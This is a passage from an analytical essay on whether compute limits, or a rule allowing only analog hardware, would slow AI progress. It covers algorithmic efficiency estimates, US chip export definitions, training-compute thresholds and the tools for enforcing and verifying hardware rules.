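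Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess that training efficiency, counting all stages of training, grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The essay doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such fast growth. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly growth would imply about a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. Much of the gain may come from better training data. For example, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute because it learned from BERT's outputs, though the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

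### Does algorithmic progress need more compute?

In the delay model, compute and algorithms are independent, so algorithms keep improving as before during a freeze. Several researchers think this is wrong and that a freeze would slow progress in both.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the efficiency gains that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated. Those gains come to about 22,000-fold over 11 years. Gundlach's team trained small language models with and without particular innovations, such as better optimisers and better ways of encoding word order. Together, the changes they tested made training only about 8 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for the innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to less than 100-fold.

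They found most of the missing gain in innovations that help more as compute grows. The most important was the transformer, which replaced an older network called the LSTM. Their LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that trend holds up to the compute developers used in 2023, the early transformer has a 352-fold advantage. A change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more text multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Including everything else, the total gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

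On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from two old ideas that became more useful as developers scaled up. At 2.1-fold a year, a freeze would leave 32% of the former rate under the delay model. The true figure would be lower, because a freeze would also stop the benefit of those two ideas from growing. A limit on compute could also make new ideas harder to find, since an innovation that works only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that energy shortages, chip shortages or regulation might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

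However, the largest model they trained had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI objects in its essay that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also ran no experiments on training data and left out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

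Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes the same distinction between innovations that depend on scale and those that don't, but treats it as a matter of degree. It estimates that the transformer improves training efficiency 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale. Multi-query attention, a method that saves memory when a model runs, doesn't affect training efficiency at any scale, though it could still let a fixed supply of chips do more work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that developers could have made many past innovations under fairly tight caps on compute.

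Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption to the delay model's, that experiments are the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. They write the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency A as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the compute available for experiments. A positive β means that each further proportional gain is harder to find than the last, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Algorithmic progress is then proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, everything slows to half speed. Under a lasting freeze, the growth rate would drift towards zero.

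How quickly it would do so depends on β. Suppose β is 1, so that a fixed amount of experimental compute adds the same absolute amount to algorithmic efficiency, A, every year. Suppose also that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that, if sustained, would multiply it by six each year. After five years of a freeze, algorithms would be 10 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 7,776 times if sixfold growth had continued. Developers would be 4.3 years behind where they would have been without the freeze, rather than the 2.4 years in the simple model.

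Whitfill and colleagues applied their equations to the time horizon, a measure developed by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. They used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems could then complete tasks that take a person a month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

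The forecast relies on a trend in which time horizons double every seven months. Ho and colleagues mention evidence that the doubling time fell to about four months in 2024. If that pace holds, AI will pass more of these milestones before compute slows, and the delays will be shorter. To check their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families and found that time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts. They don't consider this evidence decisive, and it doesn't test the assumption that matters most here, that more or better researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments.

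### If AI systems do the research

That assumption may matter more as AI takes over AI research. If thousands of automated researchers could design better experiments, or learn more from small ones, they might keep improving algorithms with a fixed supply of chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using changes in the ratio of compute to staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. More labour can make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds up research however much labour there is.

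Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted research compute directly, and about zero when they counted the number of experiments close to the size of a leading model. The second method accounts for experiments needing more compute as models grow. Both estimates use the same 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which method is right. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, because they had a figure for only one company in one year.

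In the first version, a hardware penalty would slow research directly, but extra labour could compensate. Automated researchers need compute to run, though, so the penalty would also reduce their number. In the second version, research depends on how many large experiments a developer can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in a leading training run. If a penalty shrank both by the same factor, the number of experiments would stay the same, so the penalty would set AI back once without slowing the research that followed.

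Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI contributes enough to research yet for progress to accelerate without growth in compute or staff. They measure capability in points on an Epoch AI index and estimate that raising algorithmic efficiency 2.7-fold adds about 6.5 points. For progress to accelerate on its own, those 6.5 points would have to make AI research at least 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, so 6.5 points make research only about 1.8 times as productive.

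So the feedback isn't self-sustaining yet. Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger, but they stress that the data are poor. If it is, the timing of a hardware limit could matter a great deal. If compute and staff stopped growing before the feedback became self-sustaining, progress would gradually slow down. After that point, progress could speed up even on the chips that developers already had.

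Epoch AI's essayist expects compute shortages to prevent the most extreme acceleration, but still gives perhaps a 15% chance that software will bring a roughly 100,000-fold gain in one year once AI research is automated. At that pace, software would offset a 1,000-fold hardware penalty in about seven months. The theory is also unsettled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour could replace human labour in research, but leaves compute shortages for training and experiments to future work.

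### China under US chip controls

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the closest thing to a real test of a hardware limit. But they only limit how much digital computing power Chinese developers can buy, so their effects don't show how well analog hardware would work.

In the best-known case, the lag was short. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute, as the Epoch AI essay notes. It would be easy to conclude that the controls had failed, but the delay formula suggests otherwise. Run backwards, it gives the disadvantage in effective compute that would produce a given lag, P = gᵗ:

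| Lag behind the leader | Disadvantage if g is 30 | Disadvantage if g is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 6 months | 5.5-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 12 months | 30-fold | 15-fold |

At the field's current pace, a developer with a fifth of its rival's effective compute would be only about six months behind, so a several-fold shortage of chips would probably cause only a short lag.

The lag is also an imprecise measure of the controls' effect. Chinese companies could still use chips they had bought before the rules took effect, rent others in foreign data centres, or buy smuggled ones, all of which would make the lag shorter than under a limit without gaps. American companies' larger budgets and early lead in chatbots could have made it longer, since Chinese models might have trailed even with unlimited chips. The controls began just before the release of ChatGPT, so there are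 almost no earlier comparable products from which to estimate what the lag would have been without the controls.

Distillation makes the comparison harder still, because it lets Chinese developers benefit from American compute. According to Epoch AI's essay, this may help explain how DeepSeek caught up so quickly, though the essay cites an argument that it can't explain all of the progress of Chinese models. In the data behind MIRI's estimate, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp used the least training compute of any model at its level. A shortage of chips may have pushed the company to find more efficient methods, but distillation would also reduce the compute it needed.

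The main limitation of this comparison is that Chinese developers have been able to follow others who were ahead. They could see which capabilities were possible, read published methods and learn from finished models. If every country obeyed the same hardware limit, there would be no leader to copy, and progress would depend on making new advances, which is slower. A worldwide limit could therefore cause a much longer delay than the controls on China have, even if it reduced compute by the same factor.

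### Would a temporary limit store up a later jump?

A common objection to temporary limits is that AI would advance suddenly when they ended. Researchers would keep improving algorithms and manufacturers would keep making chips while the limits were in place. Developers could then combine the better algorithms with the additional chips all at once, giving society less time to adapt than steady progress would have.

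In the delay model, if a rule froze the compute used for AI for five years while chip production continued for other purposes, algorithms would become 7,776 times as efficient and the stock of unused chips would grow 3,125-fold. When the rule ended, developers who could use all those chips immediately would jump ahead by 2.4 years' worth of progress.

But the jump would only return developers to the path they would have followed without the rule. Every capability in between would still have arrived later, which would give safety researchers and governments more time to prepare. The jump would also take months, because developers would need to build data centres and train new models. If the rule had stopped chip production too, there would be no stock of chips to release, and the 2.4-year delay would remain.

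A government could also lift the limit gradually. To return to the old path over another five years, compute would have to grow 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. If algorithms also improved sixfold a year, progress would be about 1.5 times as fast as normal over those years, rather than jumping all at once. This would work only if the government could still enforce the limit while relaxing it, and companies with idle chips would have a strong reason to push for a quicker end.

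The size of the jump also depends on how algorithmic progress relies on compute. If researchers need compute-heavy experiments to improve algorithms, they would make fewer discoveries during the freeze and have fewer to apply when it ended. If innovations help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, some of those already made would suddenly become more useful when the freeze ended, by an amount nobody could have measured in advance.

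An analog-only rule is especially vulnerable to this objection. It would forbid digital chips for AI but presumably allow them for games, weather forecasting and everything else, so those chips would keep improving and growing in number. The worse the permitted analog machines were, the larger the jump would be when the rule ended or someone broke it.

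## How the law could tell analog from digital hardware

A law that allowed AI only on analog hardware would have to define "analog", but there is no clear engineering line between analog and digital chips. Most analog AI chips contain both kinds of circuit, so lawmakers would have to decide which part determines how a chip is classified, and chipmakers would then design chips to get around that rule.

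### Possible tests

The most obvious test is how the machine represents numbers. A strict version that banned any use of bits would rule out IBM's and Mythic's analog chips along with GPUs. A loose version that accepted any chip with an analog circuit would allow a GPU with a tiny analog multiplier added.

Lawmakers could instead look at whether a chip multiplies in analog or digital circuits, since multiplying by tables of weights is nearly all of a network's arithmetic. Suppose a rule required chips to do at least 90% of their multiplications in analog. A manufacturer could take a digital processor that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and add crude analog arrays that perform 9,000 trillion. The chip's rated capacity would then be 90% analog, even if its owner never switched the arrays on.

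The percentage would also determine which training methods were legal. In the largest simulation of analog training so far, digital circuits calculated the weight changes, a step that accounts for about a third of the multiplications in training. A 90% rule would ban that method, while a 60% rule would allow it.

A third test is whether anyone can read out the weights. This addresses Hinton's concern about copying more directly, but it doesn't separate analog from digital. Engineers could measure every cell of an ordinary analog crossbar in under a second. A manufacturer could also make a digital chip with no circuit for reading its memory, and that chip would pass the test even if the developer had kept the original file of weights.

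The tests give different answers for the same hardware:

| Hardware | No bits inside | Multiplies mainly in analog | Nobody can read out the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | No | No | No |
| EnCharge's chip, with weights stored as bits | No | Yes | No |
| IBM's 64-core chip | No | Yes | No |
| Liquid-crystal device | Yes | No identifiable multiplications | Probably |

The remaining option is to ignore the type of hardware and measure its performance. That would be easier to apply, but it would limit the amount of computing power, not the kind of hardware. Most existing law takes this form.

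### The US chip rule

Export rules contain detailed legal definitions of AI hardware, although they restrict who can buy a chip rather than what anyone may use for AI. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department introduced controls on advanced computing chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The main entry for chips is 3A090. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, this entry covered neural processors and in-memory processors as well as GPUs.

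The original entry also explicitly covered analog computation. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) lists one test for digital processors, another for simpler digital units, and a third for analog or multi-level units (circuits with more than two signal levels).

A revision in October 2023 dropped the analog test and applied the entry to chips with at least one digital processing unit, Export Compliance Daily reported. The same wording was in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's online text of the rules. The bureau described the revision as expanding the controls, but a purely analog chip now falls outside the entry however fast it is.

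The current wording can be read two ways for hybrid chips. It requires "one or more digital processing units" with a high enough performance score, which suggests that only the digital units count. But the formula for the score adds up all processing units on the chip, without the word "digital". Suppose a chip's analog arrays score 6,000 and its digital circuits score 200. If only the digital units count, the chip scores 200 and is exempt, but if all units count, it scores 6,200, which is above the main threshold of 4,800. A note to the entry includes in-memory processors, but that doesn't settle the question, because an in-memory processor can be digital.

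The entry's other tests also suit digital chips better. Some data-centre chips with scores below 4,800 need a licence if their score divided by their size is high. The size includes only silicon made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. An analog chip made with older, flat transistors has no such silicon, so its score would be divided by zero.

Chip factories must also presume that the main threshold covers certain advanced logic chips unless they can show otherwise, for example by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistor count is a reasonable guide to a digital chip's computing power, but a crossbar cell needs far fewer transistors than a digital multiplier, so an analog chip could do far more multiplication within the same limit.

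Measures of data movement have a similar problem. The 2022 entry included a threshold for how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Gupta and Reddie pointed out that this speed matters little for Cerebras's WSE-2, a very large digital chip that keeps its data and computation on one piece of silicon. They said the WSE-2 fell below the entry's thresholds even though it was a strong rival to GPUs for some image networks. Analog chips that store their weights in place also need less communication. The current entry for processors no longer uses data-exchange speed as a measure.

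A weaker entry, 3A991, shows how a rule could avoid the distinction. It covers otherwise unlisted chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, and its test mentions neither digital units nor numerical precision.

### Working out the performance score

The bureau changed its formula in 2023 partly because companies didn't know what to count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) accepts a commenter's complaint that "operations" had no consistent definition in the industry. The new score counts multiply-accumulates, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total:

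score = 2 × multiply-accumulates (trillions per second) × bit length.

The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The rate is the theoretical peak, which the rule defines as the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 500 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score at that precision is therefore

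2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000,

more than three times the threshold.

For an analog chip, the rate is fairly easy to calculate but the bit length isn't. The numbers multiplied in a crossbar are a voltage and a conductance, and neither has a length in bits. A hypothetical hybrid chip might perform 350 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, which would count as 700 trillion operations if analog ones are included. It receives 8-bit inputs, stores each weight as one of 16 levels, and reads its results with 6-bit converters. Its signal is about 100 times as strong as the noise, which is equivalent to about 3 bits by the earlier formula.

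| Source of the bit length | Bits | Score | Reaches 4,800? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital number sent to the input converter | 8 | 5,600 | Yes |
| Output converter | 6 | 4,200 | No |
| Levels in a memory cell | 4 | 2,800 | No |
| Precision left after noise | 3 | 2,100 | No |

The legal definition refers to the inputs, so the first row is probably closest to it. But some chips feed in an 8-bit number one bit at a time, in eight passes, so the array never receives an 8-bit signal. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count the eight passes as one operation or eight.

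A law could avoid these arguments by assigning every analog operation a fixed bit length, such as 8 bits. This would overstate the power of very noisy chips and understate that of unusually precise ones. Or it could use the resolution of the chip's converters. The Commerce Control List already classifies some analog-to-digital converters by resolution and speed, so regulators have experience measuring them.

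The bit length decides the result only for chips near the threshold. IBM's research chip has about 4.2 million cells. Assuming each cell performs one multiply-accumulate every 100 nanoseconds, the chip would score about 670 at 8 bits, well below the threshold. Neurophos projects that its planned chip will perform 470,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, for a score of 1.88 million. Even at 1 bit, that chip would be almost 100 times over the threshold. For a chip that powerful, whether the law counts analog operations at all matters much more than how it measures their precision.

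The score also depends on manufacturers publishing a rate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they don't often publish one for general-purpose processors, which aren't on the bureau's list of intended targets. Makers of unusual analog hardware may not publish one either.

### Neural, optical and analog computers

Entry 4A004, which covers whole computers, does restrict hardware by kind. It includes "neural computers" and "optical computers" regardless of performance, along with machines whose users can control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates.

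Entry 4A004 probably has an international origin. A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to renumber its new chip entries because they were purely American controls. The bureau refused, saying the numbers were appropriate because it would submit the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export rules. Entry 4A004 belongs to the same series of numbers.

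The Commerce Control List defines a neural computer as a device designed to mimic neurons, with hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections based on earlier data. A typical analog inference chip probably doesn't qualify, because its weights come from a digital computer. An analog array that trains itself might qualify, but so might a digital chip with built-in learning circuits. The definition therefore sorts hardware by whether it learns, so it would be a better starting point for a rule about mortal computation than for one about analog chips.

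An optical computer must use light to represent data, and its logic elements must be based on "directly coupled optical devices". Neurophos's design multiplies with light but repeatedly converts between light and electricity. A court could reasonably rule either way on whether its optical parts are directly coupled.

Other entries use the term "analog computer" but don't need to distinguish it from "digital computer" because they cover both. Entry 4A101 covers both kinds if they are for missiles and can work in extreme temperatures or withstand rough conditions or radiation. Entry 4A090, the companion to the chip rule, covers digital, hybrid and analog computers, but only if they contain a chip that meets the chip rule's limits. It would not cover an analog computer without a powerful digital chip inside.

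The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2023 that 4A090 applies only to general-purpose computers, and gave DNA-sequencing machines as an example of equipment it doesn't cover. The maker of an analog machine that could run only one network might claim the same exemption.

### Laws that count training operations

Laws about AI models, rather than chips, often count the operations used in training. The EU AI Act's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

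In ordinary usage, a floating-point operation is arithmetic on numbers that a computer stores as a set of digits and an exponent, which gives the position of the point. Analog chips can instead represent numbers as electric currents, which have neither digits nor an exponent. If a court applied the ordinary meaning literally, analog multiplications wouldn't count towards the EU threshold. Developers could then avoid that threshold by moving their multiplications to analog chips, as they could with the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

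A rule that counts only floating-point operations could also miss digital chips that calculate with whole numbers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have counted both integer and floating-point operations. For example, if a developer fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations of either kind, the bill would have treated the result as a new model. But analog chips compute with currents, which are neither integers nor floating-point numbers, so this wording wouldn't clearly cover analog training.

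Lawmakers could add "or the analog equivalent". The equivalent is easy to work out for a crossbar, because multiplying by a table of a given size takes the same number of operations whether a chip uses bits or currents. It is harder for oscillators and liquid crystals, which don't perform separate multiplications. A regulator could count the operations a digital computer would need to simulate them, but a more detailed simulation would give a higher count.

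Nobody has trained a large model on analog hardware, so this gap is still theoretical for the main training run. Running a digitally trained model on analog chips doesn't change how much compute went into training it. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the EU total also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. A developer could generate that data on analog inference chips, and on a literal reading most of the chips' operations wouldn't count.

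### Measures that don't count operations

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that regulators should stop relying on FLOP for neuromorphic chips. They expect FLOP thresholds to miss powerful systems because the energy such a chip uses depends on how many pulses its units send.

The main example is IBM's NorthPole, an inference chip. Sixteen NorthPole cards generated 28,356 tokens per second with a language model of 3 billion weights, using 672 watts. An H100 generated 406 tokens per second on 700 watts. NorthPole therefore generated about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy.

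NorthPole's operations can be counted, though. It ran the model with 4-bit integers. A model with 3 billion weights needs about 6 billion operations per token if the chip multiplies by every weight, so the 16 cards were doing about 170 trillion operations per second. A law would have to count integer operations as well as floating-point ones to include them. Operations are harder to count in spiking networks, where most connections may be idle at any moment.

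One measure Kashif and colleagues propose is the energy used to produce one output on a standard test. Intel's Loihi 2 chip, for example, needs about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while GPUs need 10 to 30 millijoules to do so with similar accuracy. For a language model, the natural measure is energy per token.

Energy per token doesn't show how capable a model is. In the NorthPole comparison, a model with 3 billion weights took about 0.024 joules per token on NorthPole and 1.7 on the GPU. If energy use rose in proportion to the number of weights, NorthPole could run a model with about 220 billion weights for the same energy per token as the GPU. A cap on energy per token would therefore allow much more capable models on efficient hardware.

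The figure also depends on how the operator uses the machine. The H100 handled one request at a time, while the NorthPole system handled batches of 28. If the H100 had served 28 users at the same speed and power, NorthPole's advantage would have fallen from 73-fold to 2.6-fold.

Energy per token is more useful for estimating how much AI a site can run. At the measured rates, a megawatt would support about 42 million tokens per second on NorthPole and 580,000 on the H100. A regulator who limited a site's electricity without knowing which type of chip it used could misjudge the site's output by a factor of 73.

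The other proposed measure is a weight-change ratio, the share of a chip's weights that its learning rule has altered in a given period. A sudden rise would show that a supposedly fixed network had started learning, and the chip could report the ratio without revealing its weights.

This ratio doesn't measure capability either, since a frozen model of any size has a ratio of zero. The ratio can also be low when the change is important, as in the earlier Llama experiment, where training a small adapter recovered most of the reasoning ability lost to noise. It also wouldn't include drift in analog cells, which changes the weights without a learning rule. The ratio could still help enforce a rule that allowed inference on a chip but banned training.

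Gupta and Reddie suggest another approach based on MLPerf, a family of standard tests of how well hardware runs AI models. A regulator could measure how fast a chip ran a fixed model at a required accuracy, without deciding how many bits a voltage counts as. This would treat analog and digital chips alike, and noise would count against a chip only if it made the answers worse. But a chip specialised for a different type of network might do badly on the test and still be powerful. Gupta and Reddie recommend updating the thresholds every two years and reconsidering the measures every five.

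## What enforcing a hardware limit would take

An analog-only rule for advanced AI would be harder to enforce than a cap on total compute. Governments would have to find and monitor AI chips under either one. But an analog-only rule would presumably still allow digital chips for everything except AI, so inspectors would have to know what large digital computers were calculating, not just how many there were.

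### Stopping new digital AI chips

Production is the easiest place to start, because few factories can make advanced digital chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that as of 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced chips, and that fewer than two dozen factories could make anything more advanced than 14-nanometre chips. Governments already restrict exports of ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Satellite images and electricity records could show whether a factory had closed.

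Closing these factories would also stop production of processors for phones and laptops. A narrower ban would leave the factories open and require someone to check each design. US export rules already require something similar. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the government presumes that certain advanced chips are subject to export controls when their designer isn't on its approved lists, and in November 2026 it left factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

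Those checks mostly concern how powerful a chip is. Regulators enforcing an analog-only rule would also have to consider what buyers would do with a chip, because the same graphics chip can run games or a language model. A cap on amount avoids that question by counting every powerful chip, regardless of its use.

Governments would have much less control over the production of analog chips. Lee and colleagues built their analog training array with 130-nanometre technology, which chipmakers introduced around 2001 and doesn't need ASML's most advanced machines. Many more factories can make such chips. This would matter little under a rule that lets anyone build analog hardware, but it would be a serious problem for a cap on the number of analog chips. It would also be a problem for a rule requiring analog chips to be uncopyable, since inspectors would have to check designs from many more suppliers.

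Some analog designs would still depend on the chokepoints. Neurophos's planned processor needs a lot of high-bandwidth memory, and most other designs for large models rely on digital circuits for attention or control. Older factories can also make digital chips. These would be slow and inefficient, but developers would have a reason to build them if the permitted analog machines were worse, so the ban would have to cover older factories too.

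### Finding the chips that already exist

A ban on production wouldn't affect the digital chips already in data centres. Scher and colleagues propose locating them through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Even a small share of missing chips could matter. Suppose the world had 10 million chips as powerful as an H100 and inspectors found 99% of them. A developer running the other 100,000 at half speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level that MIRI's draft treaty would ban, in under six hours. A single site with that many chips would be hard to hide because it would draw about 125 megawatts. Smaller groups of chips would be easier to hide, and developers are getting better at linking distant chips. According to Ansari, startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections,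 though it is unclear whether this method can produce models that keep up with the leading ones.

The type of rule also affects whether owners cooperate. Under a cap, a company could register its chips, move them to a monitored site and keep earning money from permitted AI work. Under an analog-only rule, registering the chips would mean giving up that income, so owners would have a stronger reason to hide them. A government could offer to buy the chips, but that would add to the cost.

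A recent US rule shows that the law can reach chips after their sale. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies, or those from certain other countries, access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. This is the score described earlier, on which an H100 gets 16,000, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

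National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to such companies. Data centres already renting to them had 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule limits amount and relies on the existing definitions of controlled chips, so a data centre full of purely analog chips would apparently count as zero.

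Tracking chips has been difficult even for this narrower purpose. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

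### Telling AI from other digital computing

If digital chips remained legal for weather forecasting and scientific research, inspectors would need to recognise AI when it ran on them. AI training has a distinctive pattern of power use, network traffic and memory access. Ansari cites classifiers that identified it with 95% accuracy across ten types of network when operators weren't trying to hide anything, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who were.

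A classifier with 95% accuracy would also raise mostly false alarms when AI training is rare. Suppose a computing centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are illegal AI training, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the 100 illegal jobs, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 legal ones. Inspectors would have to investigate all 590 alarms, and about five out of six would be false.

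Inference would be harder to police than training, because small language models can run on home computers. Enforcing a rule that covered every such model would require inspecting those computers. Lawmakers would more likely set a size below which digital AI remained legal, which would make the rule partly a cap on the amount of computing.

Enforcing a simple cap on the number of chips wouldn't require anyone to identify AI, but enforcing a more selective cap would. MIRI's draft allows inference with existing models but bans large training runs, so inspectors would have to distinguish the two, which at first would require continuing physical access to the chips. The US rule on remote access exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, so officials also have to know what customers do with the chips.

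### Checking where a model was trained

If a law banned digital training but allowed analog inference, a regulator would need to know where a chip's weights came from.

One tool for this is a training record. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and notes which data came next. An inspector later picks a stretch of the record, repeats that part of the training, and checks whether the result matches the next saved weights. Ansari considers the method promising but says it needs more research, because current versions aren't provably secure and nobody has made one that works efficiently at the scale of leading models.

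This tool works better on digital hardware, which an analog-only rule would ban, than on analog hardware. A digital computer can repeat a calculation almost exactly, but a noisy analog machine can't. The inspector would therefore have to accept analog results within some range, which would make a false record harder to detect. If the rule capped the amount of hardware instead of restricting the type, developers would still train on digital machines, and the method could work as designed.

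A regulator could avoid needing records by allowing only analog chips that nobody can load weights onto. That would outlaw the inference chips now on sale and leave only chips that have to be trained from scratch. Even then, these chips could be trained to imitate the answers of a hidden digital model.

Existing models would also be hard to control. Developers have published the weights of many capable models, and nobody can recall those files. A law could permit these models on analog chips, but inspectors would have to distinguish an old model from one that someone had recently improved on a digital computer. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to Ansari, so it would be easier to miss. Small training runs are also harder to detect than large ones under a cap.

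### Binding every capable state

A limit in one country would mainly help its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China might gain a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up, unless it covered them too. Scher and colleagues propose relying first on export controls, sanctions and visa bans to bring other countries in.

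These estimates apply to any halt, but governments would find an analog-only rule harder to accept. Under a cap, each government could keep some digital AI, and inspections would mostly compare numbers of chips. An analog-only rule would require each government to show that its military and intelligence computers weren't running AI. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors examine secret work or trust their rivals not to cheat. If Hinton is right about the advantages of digital AI, a government that cheated would gain a great deal.

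An analog-only rule would also affect countries unequally. The United States has the leading digital chip designers, while Peking University and Anatrix are among the more prominent developers of analog chips. American officials might reasonably suspect that the rule would favour China.

The leverage from controlling advanced factories may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Ansari cites similar judgements, but also a report that some Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Export controls can help a country catch up faster by giving it more reason to build its own industry. An analog-only rule would give every country more reason to build its own analog factories,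 as well as secret digital ones.

### How ready the verification tools are

Ansari lists 20 hardware-level tools and rates how close each is to use, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are one author's judgement, based on published research, and the list doesn't systematically cover neuromorphic, optical or quantum hardware. The table pairs some of the ratings with the likely effect of a move to analog chips.

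| Tool | Ansari's rating | Likely effect of analog chips |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Deployable now | Inspectors must recognise many more designs |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for finding large sites | Less useful if the chips save energy |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | Harder to keep complete if many older factories make the chips |
| Location checks | Near-term, using software | The chip needs a digital security circuit |
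| Operation counters on the chip | Needs research | No digital instructions to count in the analog part |
| Licences that expire | Needs research for secure versions | The chip needs a digital circuit that can stop the analog part |

Power monitoring can reveal a large computing site, but it can't distinguish AI from a climate simulation without other evidence. Ansari found no published figures for how often it would raise false alarms.

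To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. A worldwide network might need only several dozen servers and cost under $1 million over several years.

Nvidia's H100 already has basic counters that track its operations, memory use and power consumption, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying them. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This might slow the chip down, but nobody has measured by how much.

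With expiring licences, a chip would stop or slow down unless an authority regularly renewed its permission to run. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, they would take up

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

of the total. On an analog chip with only a billion transistors, the same blocks would take up 40%. Its designers could use fewer blocks, but the protection would then be easier to defeat.

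These designs don't have to be unbreakable. Ansari distinguishes between companies that want to avoid a rule, well-funded groups outside government, and states with specialised laboratories. Against the first two, the protection only has to make breaking it more expensive than complying. A state could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious because it could affect every chip of that type.

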